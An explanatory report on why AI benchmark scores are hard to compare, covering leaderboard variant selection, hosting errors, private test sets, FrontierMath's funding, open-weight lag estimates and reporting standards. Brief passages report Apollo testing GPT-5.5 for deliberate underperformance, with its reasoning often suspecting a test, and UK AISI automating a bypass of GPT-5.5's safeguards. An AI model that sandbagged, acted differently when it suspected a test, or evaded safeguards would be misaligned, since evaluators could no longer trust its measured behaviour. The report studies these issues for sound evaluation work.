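Maverick's experimental version was one of many variants that developers tested on the arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 anonymous variants from Meta and ten from Google in random comparisons collected from the arena between January and March 2025. A developer could test variants privately and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the arena.

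Arena scores work like chess ratings. If model A has a score of *a* and model B a score of *b*, the expected share of votes for A is

*P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))*.

A lead of 11 points corresponds to winning 51.6% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points to 64%.

Picking the best of many variants raises the expected score even if all are equally good, because some get lucky votes. To show this, Cohere submitted two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This doesn't refute the study's point, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

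Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real voter preference. If the developer releases the better version, customers get the improvement too.

The size of the advantage is disputed. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another, about 50 points from testing twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated scores were assumed to vary. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Arena also argues that new votes after release gradually remove the advantage, which is right as long as the released model is the one people voted on before release, but that was not the case with Maverick.

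The two sides also disagree about fairness. The study found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Arena says it published the policy in March 2024, that anyone could use it, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer who wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public model. Scores based on votes from before release are preliminary until enough new votes come in. The April version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let developers choose a system prompt for a public model, but the later version omits that sentence.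 Many entries now include the effort level, and some include the harness.

Arena did not adopt the study's two main proposals, which were to publish every private score and to limit developers to about three variants at a time. Developers can still test several variants and withdraw the ones they don't want.

### Open weights on someone else's servers

A tester can download an open-weight model's exact parameters and control everything else about how it runs. But the largest models need expensive hardware, so many testers pay a hosting company to run them and face some of the same uncertainty as with a closed model.

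Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, with four runs each and everything else unchanged. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and some had a lower token limit than they advertised. Others openly set limits too low for the test. For example, gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA-Diamond, so Epoch AI left out the hosts that didn't allow that many.

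Epoch AI reached some hosts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies. In one error that was especially hard to spot, the effort setting for gpt-oss never correctly reached Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A tester who used only that route could have concluded that extra thinking doesn't help gpt-oss.

Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which makes unreliable hosts look worse than they would if the tester kept retrying. This is a fair way to judge hosts but not models, and the same problem affects tests of closed models. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the 48 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, eight runs had connection errors, which it generally counted as failures. The published score was 2%, but it could have been up to 17 points higher without the errors.

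Even the developer's own service can give different results through different interfaces. MiniMax's 23-point gap on tau-bench is the most extreme example, though the company reported the figure itself. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Standard interfaces make it easy to switch between models, but they may leave out features a model needs. Anthropic, for instance, supports only some of its features through the OpenAI-style interface.

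Hosts also had more trouble with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. Early tests of an open model, which get the most attention, are therefore the most likely to understate its performance.

### Why developers keep settings secret

Developers rarely explain why they withhold a particular setting. Competition is an obvious reason. ARC Prize thinks most of the new algorithmic work at leading labs goes into how a system builds, checks and combines lines of reasoning, so a full description would help rivals copy it. Visible reasoning would also give rivals better material for *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 covered suspected distillation as well.

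Security is another reason to withhold configuration details, because someone who knows exactly what triggers a filter can get around it more easily. OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators report the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards, but "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns".

These reasons justify withholding some details but not others. Publishing the number of samples behind a score, the effort level or the number of questions in a test would help a rival very little. For example, xAI disclosed that Grok 3's score came from 64 answers without revealing any method.

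### Checks and their limits

The simplest safeguard is a dated version name, such as o4-mini-2025-04-16, which lets testers request the same version later. The name should fix the model's parameters, but not necessarily its filters, its fallback model or the software that runs it.

A tester can also repeat a benchmark regularly to look for unannounced changes, but this takes many runs. If a model scores 80% on 200 questions, the difference between one run in May and one in June has a margin of error of up to eight points. Sixteen runs each month would reduce the margin to two points, enough to notice a three-point drop, but would require 3,200 answers a month. The tester also can't tell from the score alone what caused a change.

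Testers can compare a host's answers from an open model with those from a copy they run themselves. This can show whether the host has quantized the model, and possibly reveal some software errors. But according to Epoch AI, the tester needs a correct local copy, knowledge of the host's software, and control over settings such as the random seed, which not every host allows. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a closed model because they have no copy to run.

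Reference results are more practical. If a developer publishes a score with its full settings, a host or tester can try to reproduce it before running anything else. Epoch AI did something similar with DeepSeek-V3.2. It wanted to run the model through the hosting company Fireworks to keep FrontierMath's private problems off the developer's servers, so it first checked that the model did equally well there on public benchmarks. The results matched, but Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI tested only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise. A match on public benchmarks also can't rule out a fault that appears only on longer or harder tasks.

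Some evaluators see more than customers do. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo, a group that tests models for deception, access to hidden reasoning where their tests require it. Apollo used this access to check whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test if a high score might lead OpenAI to restrict it. The model still answered correctly, so its answers alone raised no concern. But in 52% of these runs, its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison runs. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. Other researchers can't check this, because OpenAI decides who sees the reasoning.

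## Does it matter whether a test is public or private, and who runs it?

Developers keep some information secret, and many newer benchmarks also have hidden questions, so readers have to trust the people who hold those questions. "Open evaluation" can mean public questions, public code and settings, or a tester independent of the model's developer, and a benchmark can offer one of these without the others.

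| Test | Public questions? | Public code and settings? | Who runs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Yes | Several public programs, but developers often omit their settings | Anyone |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | Depends on the tester | Developers, and the exam's makers for the official ranking |
| FrontierMath | Only 12 problems | Partly | Epoch AI, and OpenAI in-house |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | No | Thinking level and cost | ARC Prize |
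| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | Budget and harness | A US government centre |
| Z.ai Code Bench | No | No | Z.ai, on its own models |

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a single independent evaluator had tested every model in the same harness on only six of 17 well-known benchmarks. Three of the six have public questions and three have private ones, so a benchmark can be independently run whether or not its questions are private. Scores on four others, including MMLU and Terminal-Bench, came largely from developers or from whoever submitted a result.

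### Leaks and trust

Outsiders can find faults in a public test. Sun and colleagues found the leaked fixes in SWE-Bench Pro because they could inspect the test environment. If a private test had the same fault, only its owner could find it, and readers might never hear about it.

But people copy public questions into forums and code repositories, and developers collect those pages as training text, so the next model may have been trained on the answers. Some benchmark makers add a *canary string*, a distinctive line of text that helps developers find and remove the questions, but it doesn't help when someone copies a question without that line.

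Private questions can leak too. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers. ARC Prize's hidden puzzles are only "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen them. With an open-weight model, evaluators can avoid sending out the questions by running the model on their own machines.

*What information should AI evaluators share*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends a compromise in which evaluators publish some of the questions and withhold the rest. If a model does much better on the published questions, it has probably seen them or very similar ones. However, developers can use published questions to generate new ones for training, so ISED thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

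### Scores on public and hidden questions

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it was about as good as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI (2026) had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them. But DeepSeek could have picked ones on which its model did well, which would produce a gap even if no questions had leaked.

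CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides more detail. The last two columns compare the *odds* of success, which are the share of a test that a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. Odds are more informative than percentage points when scores are close to 100%.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Opus's odds ÷ GLM's | GPT-5.5's odds ÷ GLM's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
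| GPQA-Diamond | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| PortBench | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | Public | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | Public | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 2.3 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.5 has a much larger lead over GLM-5.2 on the private software test than on the public one, which would make sense if GLM had learned from leaked questions. But Opus 4.8 leads GLM by the same amount on both, and GPT-5.5 is also far ahead on CTF-Archive, which is public. Leakage may explain some of GLM's weakness on PortBench, but the tests also require different skills, and we can't separate the two explanations using these scores.

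*How far behind are open models* estimates that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. It suggests that developers of open models filter test questions out of their training data less thoroughly, or train their models towards the tests.

That is plausible, but other things could widen the gap on private benchmarks. The three reasoning tests, where open models were furthest behind, are all private. Evaluators who want to protect private questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a score. Closed models may also have an advantage if their developers have kept private questions from earlier tests. To measure the effect cleanly, an evaluator could divide one pool of questions at random, publish half and compare the scores on each half.

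### The ownership of FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems. Journalists explained that the problems were kept secret so that AI companies couldn't train on them. Readers didn't know that one of those companies, OpenAI, had paid for the problems and had access to them.

Under the contract, Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it received shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. *bruce's Shortform* recounts that the December 20 version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. But Epoch AI still didn't explain who owned the problems. In January 2025, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew wider attention to the matter.

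Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems that it would get without solutions. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI admitted that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement, and promised to tell future contributors and the public about funding and data access from the start.

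OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems, and one commenter urged Epoch to get it in writing. Even without training on the problems, a developer with the answers can test many versions of a model or harness and keep the one that scores best, which rivals without the answers can't do.

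The 50 held-back solutions were supposed to guard against such advantages, but Epoch AI was still preparing that set when the dispute began. The set is also so small that it would catch only a very large advantage. If a model can really solve 25% of the problems, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 13 points between its scores on the 50 held-back problems and the other 250.

OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers still use FrontierMath, so the economist Paul Romer was premature when he wrote of "the collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark and access to answers are a reason to be cautious when comparing its FrontierMath scores with other companies', but not when comparing two models from companies that never had the answers. Our World in Data now mentions the funding in the notes to its FrontierMath data.

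### Tests that only the developer can run

A developer's in-house test has none of the three kinds of openness. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it reported a 50% improvement over GLM-5.2 on its internal Z.ai Code Bench, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That could be a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%, and nobody outside Z.ai can rerun the test. OpenAI's shifting hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra also came from an internal test.

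In-house tests can still be useful to the company that builds them, because it can base them on its customers' real work and keep them off the web. But the company can also keep adjusting a test until its new model looks good, without anyone else noticing.

Developers can also run a public test in their own way. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (2026) says that the model ran in Anthropic's Claude Code at maximum effort, and that Z.ai credited each task with every capability achieved in any of three rounds, much like pass@3. CAISI used a different harness and measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 in early July, then 24% in a second report two weeks later. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the model, though GLM-5.3 may well be much better than GLM-5.2. Z.ai did publish its settings, so others can repeat the test.

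### How independent evaluators work

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in version 5 of its index. Five are private and make up 60% of a model's score. Artificial Analysis runs four of the nine tests once per task and the others three to five times. It publishes the weights, the number of questions and many of its prompts, so outsiders can check the method even though they can't see most of the questions.

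CAISI tests agents in a simple public harness and limits them by *weighted tokens*:

*W = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input*.

If an agent writes 100,000 tokens, receives 200,000 tokens of new text and processes 10 million input tokens in total, including re-reading, it uses 346,000 weighted tokens. The limit is 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. A weighted limit is fairer to long runs than a plain token limit, because re-reading is cheap.

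For open-weight models, CAISI uses the developer's recommended settings. It ran GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision because Z.ai seems to do the same for its own customers, and it first reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public benchmarks to rule out errors in its setup. It also used Z.ai's own prompt for mathematics problems; scores were 5–10% lower without it. An evaluator who gave every model the same plain prompt would have put GLM-5.2 further behind.

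Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, with 16 runs per model on GPQA-Diamond, and copies the results of others from outside leaderboards.

Evaluators also differ in who pays them and what access they get. Epoch AI, for example, has accepted money from OpenAI, whose models it tests. Evaluators often need a developer's cooperation too. ARC Prize could test o3 four months before its release only because OpenAI let it. CAISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safety filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but a customer with the filters on may get lower scores. An evaluator that depends on a developer's cooperation could also hesitate to publish an embarrassing result. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose any relationship with the developer.

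A government body doesn't need a developer's money, but it answers to politicians. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to the US commerce secretary that CAISI had lost one leader after four days and another after three months. He also asked why it had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. This is a reason for other groups to measure the same models, though it doesn't show that CAISI's capability scores are wrong.

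In July 2026, NIST started a separate programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), to make hidden tests more widely available. Researchers can contribute unpublished datasets, and NIST tests leading models on them. Developers can also submit models. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST scores every model by the same rules, and developers never see the data. The first tasks test image-processing models in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST plans to expand in four phases and warns that results from so few tasks may not predict performance on other tasks. For now, AITE can't show which model is best at programming or mathematics.

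### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones differ by a factor of two or more. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate a lag of about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months in cybersecurity and a September estimate of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture.

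Most of these estimates use roughly the same definition:

*lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model that scored at least as high*.

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same score thresholds on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. This lag measures how old a closed model is when an open one catches up with it. It can't be used to predict how long today's best closed models will stay ahead.

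GLM-5.2, from June 2026, is useful for comparing methods because many groups tested it. In *How far behind is open-source AI*, yaroslavvb calculated its lag from the Artificial Analysis index. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* covers 70 short hacking tasks and The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Its row below applies the formula to the scores Epoch AI publishes.

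| Basis for GLM-5.2's lag | Closed model it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about programming | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| All tests (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
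| The Last Ones (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |

The model is the same in every row, so the range from 2 to 7 months must come from the tests, the settings, chance and the method of calculation. Z.ai's claim about its own model gives the shortest lag.

Part of the disagreement comes from converting scores into months. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months, while CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight. Epoch's ECI gives a similar lag for that model, which scores 149.2. The first closed model to score as high was GPT-5, more than eight months earlier. Kimi K2.6, an open model released the same week as V4 Pro, scores 151.0 and is only five months behind. The best closed score barely rose between August and November 2025, then jumped with Gemini 3 Pro, so a difference of less than two points, well within the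 margin of error, changes the lag by more than three months.

Kimi K3, from July 2026, has an ECI score of 157.3 and a lag of 4.4 months. At the two ends of its 90% confidence interval, the lag would be 2.8 or 7.1 months. The margin of error for this one model covers nearly the whole range of late 2026 estimates. Estimates of "about three months" and "six to seven" therefore may not really disagree unless the evaluators have measured many models, or the same tasks, with little noise.

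In cybersecurity, though, there is good evidence of a wide gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks. GLM-5.2 had lagged by only about four months because the closed models it matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which UK AISI counts among the largest jumps it has seen.

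Even within cybersecurity, the choice of test can change which model scores higher. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8%, but scored only 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks.

Settings seem to explain less of the gap than the choice of tests. UK AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models, because it didn't tune the harness for them. But when it raised the token limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models as before.

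## What reporting standards have been proposed?

Readers can compare the different estimates of GLM-5.2's lag only because evaluators such as CAISI and UK AISI published many of their settings. Since 2025, government institutes, academics and OpenAI have proposed lists of what an evaluation report should contain. The proposals overlap considerably, but none requires developers to explain the scores in their release tables.

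### Government guidance

The main American text, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft. CAISI published it on January 30, 2026, and it sets out voluntary practices for tests that software can run and grade. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, and in early December NIST's list of the centre's news still showed no final version. The centre, now called CAISSI, has also published a separate draft on measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on that draft until February 22, 2027.

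NIST AI 800-2 covers evaluation from the choice of benchmark to the final report. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the draft practice by practice. Under these practices, evaluators should document their settings, including the number of trials per question, and estimate the uncertainty of the result. They should consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the average, and they should claim no more than the test supports. The draft lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what the model did, as an emerging practice.

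The Princeton researchers think this is a good foundation but too focused on accuracy. A model that solves 70% of tasks may fail the same 30% every time, or it may fail different tasks on each run. A company can avoid using a model for tasks it always fails, but not if the failures are unpredictable. The researchers therefore want evaluators to run every task several times (they used five runs), reword the instructions and check whether the model can predict when it is likely to fail. In their tests of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability barely improved.

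Five runs cost five times as much as one. Miller's formula shows that a tester who only wants to rank models can usually get more precision by spending the same money on extra questions. The Princeton advice is more useful to a company that plans to let an agent work unsupervised.

In July 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide builds on NIST's draft and is also voluntary.

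The Network says evaluators should always grade every model's answers with the same criteria and the same grader. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt and settings depends on what they want to learn. They should keep the prompt fixed if they want to know how well that particular prompt works, but adapt it to each model if they want to know what the model is capable of.

If a tester adapts a prompt by trying twenty versions and reports the best result on the same questions, part of the gain is luck. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation and suggests dividing the questions into three groups. The tester explores with two to five questions, tunes the settings on 70–80% of the set, and uses the remaining 20–30% only once, for the reported score. Testers should also keep a record of the settings they tried and rejected.

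This split makes results on a small benchmark much less precise. GPQA-Diamond would have only about 40 to 60 questions left for the final score, so the margin of error for a model that scores 80% would grow from just under six points to between ten and twelve. The Network describes the percentages in the split as a rule of thumb. A tester could avoid the loss of precision by tuning on similar questions from another source.

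The guide also says evaluators should report the reasoning effort beside the result and record the model version, the hosting company, whether the safeguards were on, the number of trials and the rule for combining them. To make a later rerun possible, they should save the prompt templates, the exact version of the test code and the complete logs, including those of any model that graded the answers. Many of the guide's practices apply to agent tests, but it doesn't cover those tests in detail. Harnesses and token budgets matter most in agent tests, so evaluators who follow only this guide could leave out important settings.

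Canada's guidance, a blog post by ISED, applies to both developers and outside evaluators. At a minimum, ISED wants them to state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. It also wants a confidence interval with almost every score. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. This warning is sensible when a reader has only the two totals, but a paired comparison of the individual answers might still find a real difference.

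ISED points evaluators to a report template from CAISI and expects such templates to become more common. It warns that a rigid template could encourage gaming, and prefers one that evaluators can adapt to different kinds of tests.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the proposed standard most closely tied to binding law. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Internal validity* means that the result reflects what the test was meant to measure rather than, for example, a bug. *External validity* means that the result also holds outside the test, and *reproducibility* means that others can obtain it again. The chapter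 deals with serious risks from the most capable models, so a developer can follow it and still publish a programming score at launch without explaining it.

### Research proposals

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in 2025, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Developers use these tests to help decide whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so readers need to know how a score affected that decision. The standard includes a three-page template for developers, with examples of good answers, and outsiders can use the same criteria to judge a finished report. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), the criteria include example questions and a detailed account of how the tester drew out the model's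 abilities.

A list of required items is only useful if people agree on what counts as providing them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) sets unusually precise thresholds:

| Item | Counts as disclosed | Counts only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | A release number or other exact identifier | The benchmark's name |
| Set of tasks | The number of tasks, or the words "full set" | "The test set" |
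| Test environment | An identifier calculated from the contents of the software package | A version label in a code repository |
| Sampling | The method and the number of attempts per task | The method alone |
| Cost | Input and output tokens, dollars at a stated rate, or running time | An approximate number of calls to the model |

By these rules, a table that lists "SWE-bench Verified" with no version is only a partial disclosure of the benchmark. The strict rule for test environments is reasonable, because software can change while its version label stays the same, as happened with the filters behind Claude Fable 5. But a report could satisfy the cost rule by giving only running time, and a buyer couldn't work out from that what the model costs to use.

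Researchers have also built a common file format for evaluation results. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, give the example of Meta's old LLaMA 65B model, which has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8. The difference came from the harnesses, but a reader who saw only the scores couldn't have known that. A record in the new format has four main blocks:

- *Source*: who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and whether the score comes from a test run or from a paper or leaderboard.
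- *Model*: its name and developer, and the service or software that ran it.
- *Settings*: for example, the temperature, the number of samples and the token limit.
- *Results*: the score, its uncertainty, the range of possible values and whether a higher number is better. A score of 0.31 could be good on a test of toxic language and poor on a programming test.

A fifth, optional block links to a file with the prompt, answer and score for each question. For agents, the file can hold every command and result.

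A converter fills in most of the record from the test log if evaluators use one of three common testing programs (HELM, lm-eval-harness or Inspect AI). Another program checks that the required fields are present and valid, and warns about duplicates. Once the maintainers have accepted a record, nobody can overwrite it, and corrections appear separately. If two sources report different scores, as they did for LLaMA, the database keeps both.

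The format accepts incomplete records, so a valid record can lack settings that a reader needs. If the temperature is unknown, for example, the record marks it as missing instead of giving a default value. Batzner and colleagues chose this approach because a stricter format would have excluded many existing results. By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results from 2,273 benchmarks.

Evaluation Cards show readers what information is missing. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations. Their software combines Every Eval Ever records with descriptions of the benchmarks and basic facts about the models. It also matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Matching needs care because a general name like "gpt-4" can refer to different versions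 over time.

The software then traces each score to its exact source. GPT-5's 0.994 on "MATH", for instance, turns out to be its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller test, as listed by Artificial Analysis. Each card has four signals:

- *Reproducibility* flags missing settings, such as the token limit or the prompt.
- *Completeness* measures how much of the expected documentation exists.
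- *Provenance* identifies whether the developer or someone else reported the score.
- *Comparability* flags differences in setup, and scores for the same test that differ by more than 5%.

The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the project, invites developers to submit their own results and report errors. It asks for the harness and, for agents, the limits on each run. The signals make missing information easy to find, but they can't show whether the information provided is enough. For example, a record that lists reasoning as "high" looks complete, but "high" can mean different amounts of thinking for different models.

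Some researchers go further and treat a benchmark score as a measure of the whole inference system, not just the model. A system can use a million tokens to extend one line of reasoning, generate many complete answers and choose one by vote, or search among partly finished answers. These methods can produce very different scores, but if a report gives only the token budget, readers can't tell which one the system used.

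This approach also clarifies what it means to reproduce a result. An *exact replay* produces the same words again, which requires control over the model, the software and the random choices. *Distributional reproducibility* requires only that new runs produce similar average scores, within the range expected by chance. With a closed model, outsiders can usually hope only for the second kind, and even that fails if the developer changes the service without telling them.

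### OpenAI's disclosure list

In its playbook of May 2026, OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators report six things:

- the claim that the test is meant to support
- the content of the tasks, in enough detail to show what skills they require
- the system, including the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money
- the methods the tester used to get the best from the model
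- the checks for problems that could make the score misleading

The claim comes first because it determines whether the tester should use a shared setup or the strongest one for each model, and what else the report must include. For example, a tester who claims that a model can do something has to explain why a capable user could build a similar harness.

To support a claim that a model's safeguards work, a report should describe the attack used to test them and the resources behind it. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a way to bypass them and built a harness that applied the bypass automatically throughout a conversation. A test with simple prompts would have supported only the weaker claim that the safeguards stop simple prompts.

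OpenAI's validity checks cover leaked answers, shortcuts, refusals, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. Evaluators should say how they looked for each problem and how confirmed cases affected the score.

The list is practical, and it is the only one here that groups cost and number of attempts with tokens. But OpenAI wrote it for outside evaluators and doesn't promise to follow it in its own release tables. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline for its models in Codex, its own coding product. This is a good way to measure what Codex customers get, but it would bias a comparison if the evaluator ran rival models in a simpler harness.

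### What the proposals have in common

The table compares the general proposals on eight items that can change how a reader interprets a score. "Named" means the proposal mentions the item specifically. "General" means a broader request, such as documenting all settings, would cover the item, and a dash means the item isn't among the proposal's main requests. Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards share a column because the cards take their test data from Every Eval Ever's records.

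| Item | NIST draft | Network guide | ISED | Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking setting | General | Named | General | Named | Named |
| Token budget | General | General | General | Named | Named |
| Cost | – | – | – | General | Named |
| Harness | General | General | General | Named | Named |
| Number of attempts | Named | Named | General | Named | Named |
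| Uncertainty | Named | Named | Named | Named | – |
| Model version | General | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Evaluator's independence | – | – | Named | Named | – |

No column in the table includes all eight items. The government documents are stronger on statistics, and OpenAI's list is stronger on budgets and harnesses. NIST and the Network treat cost as something for testers to control when they plan a test, not as a result to publish. OpenAI's list omits the margin of error, so a report could follow the whole list and still present a two-point lead on 100 tasks as meaningful.

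"Named" is also a weaker requirement in the data formats than in the other columns. Every Eval Ever has a field for the thinking setting but accepts records that leave it empty.

### A complete record for one score

Suppose a university group tests Larch 2, an invented closed model, on RepairTest, an invented benchmark of software repairs. A release table would contain only "62.0%". A record that covers all eight items, along with the claim and the validity checks from OpenAI's list, could look like this:

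| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Comparison with five other models under the same conditions, not an estimate of Larch's best performance |
| Score | 62.0%, from 992 successes in 1,600 attempts |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 57.9% to 66.1% for tasks of this kind |
| Benchmark | RepairTest version 1.2, full set of 400 tasks, 100 of them public |
| Model version | larch-2-2026-10-14, through the developer's API, November 3–5, 2026 |
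| Thinking setting | High, the third of four levels |
| Temperature | 1, the developer's default |
| Safeguards | On, with no fallback model; 8 refusals counted as failures |
| Harness | Version 3.1 of a public harness with a command line and file editor, no internet access; exact software package published |
| Budget per attempt | 5 million tokens, including re-reading, and two hours; 48 attempts reached a limit and failed |
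| Attempts | Four per task, averaged (pass@1) |
| Results by task | 184 tasks solved in all four attempts, 120 in some and 96 in none |
| Score at smaller budgets | 55.0% at 1 million tokens, 60.0% at 2.5 million |
| Average token use | 100,000 new input, 1.1 million re-read input and 40,000 output |
| Cost | $0.82 per attempt at November 2026 prices, or $1.32 per success |
| Grading | Hidden software tests, the same for every model |
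| Validity checks | A second model screened all passing attempts and people reviewed the suspicious ones; 16 that copied a fix left in the project's files counted as failures |
| Evaluator | University group; the developer gave it free access worth $1,312 but didn't see the results before publication |
| Unknown | Any instructions, quantization or parallel sampling on the developer's servers |

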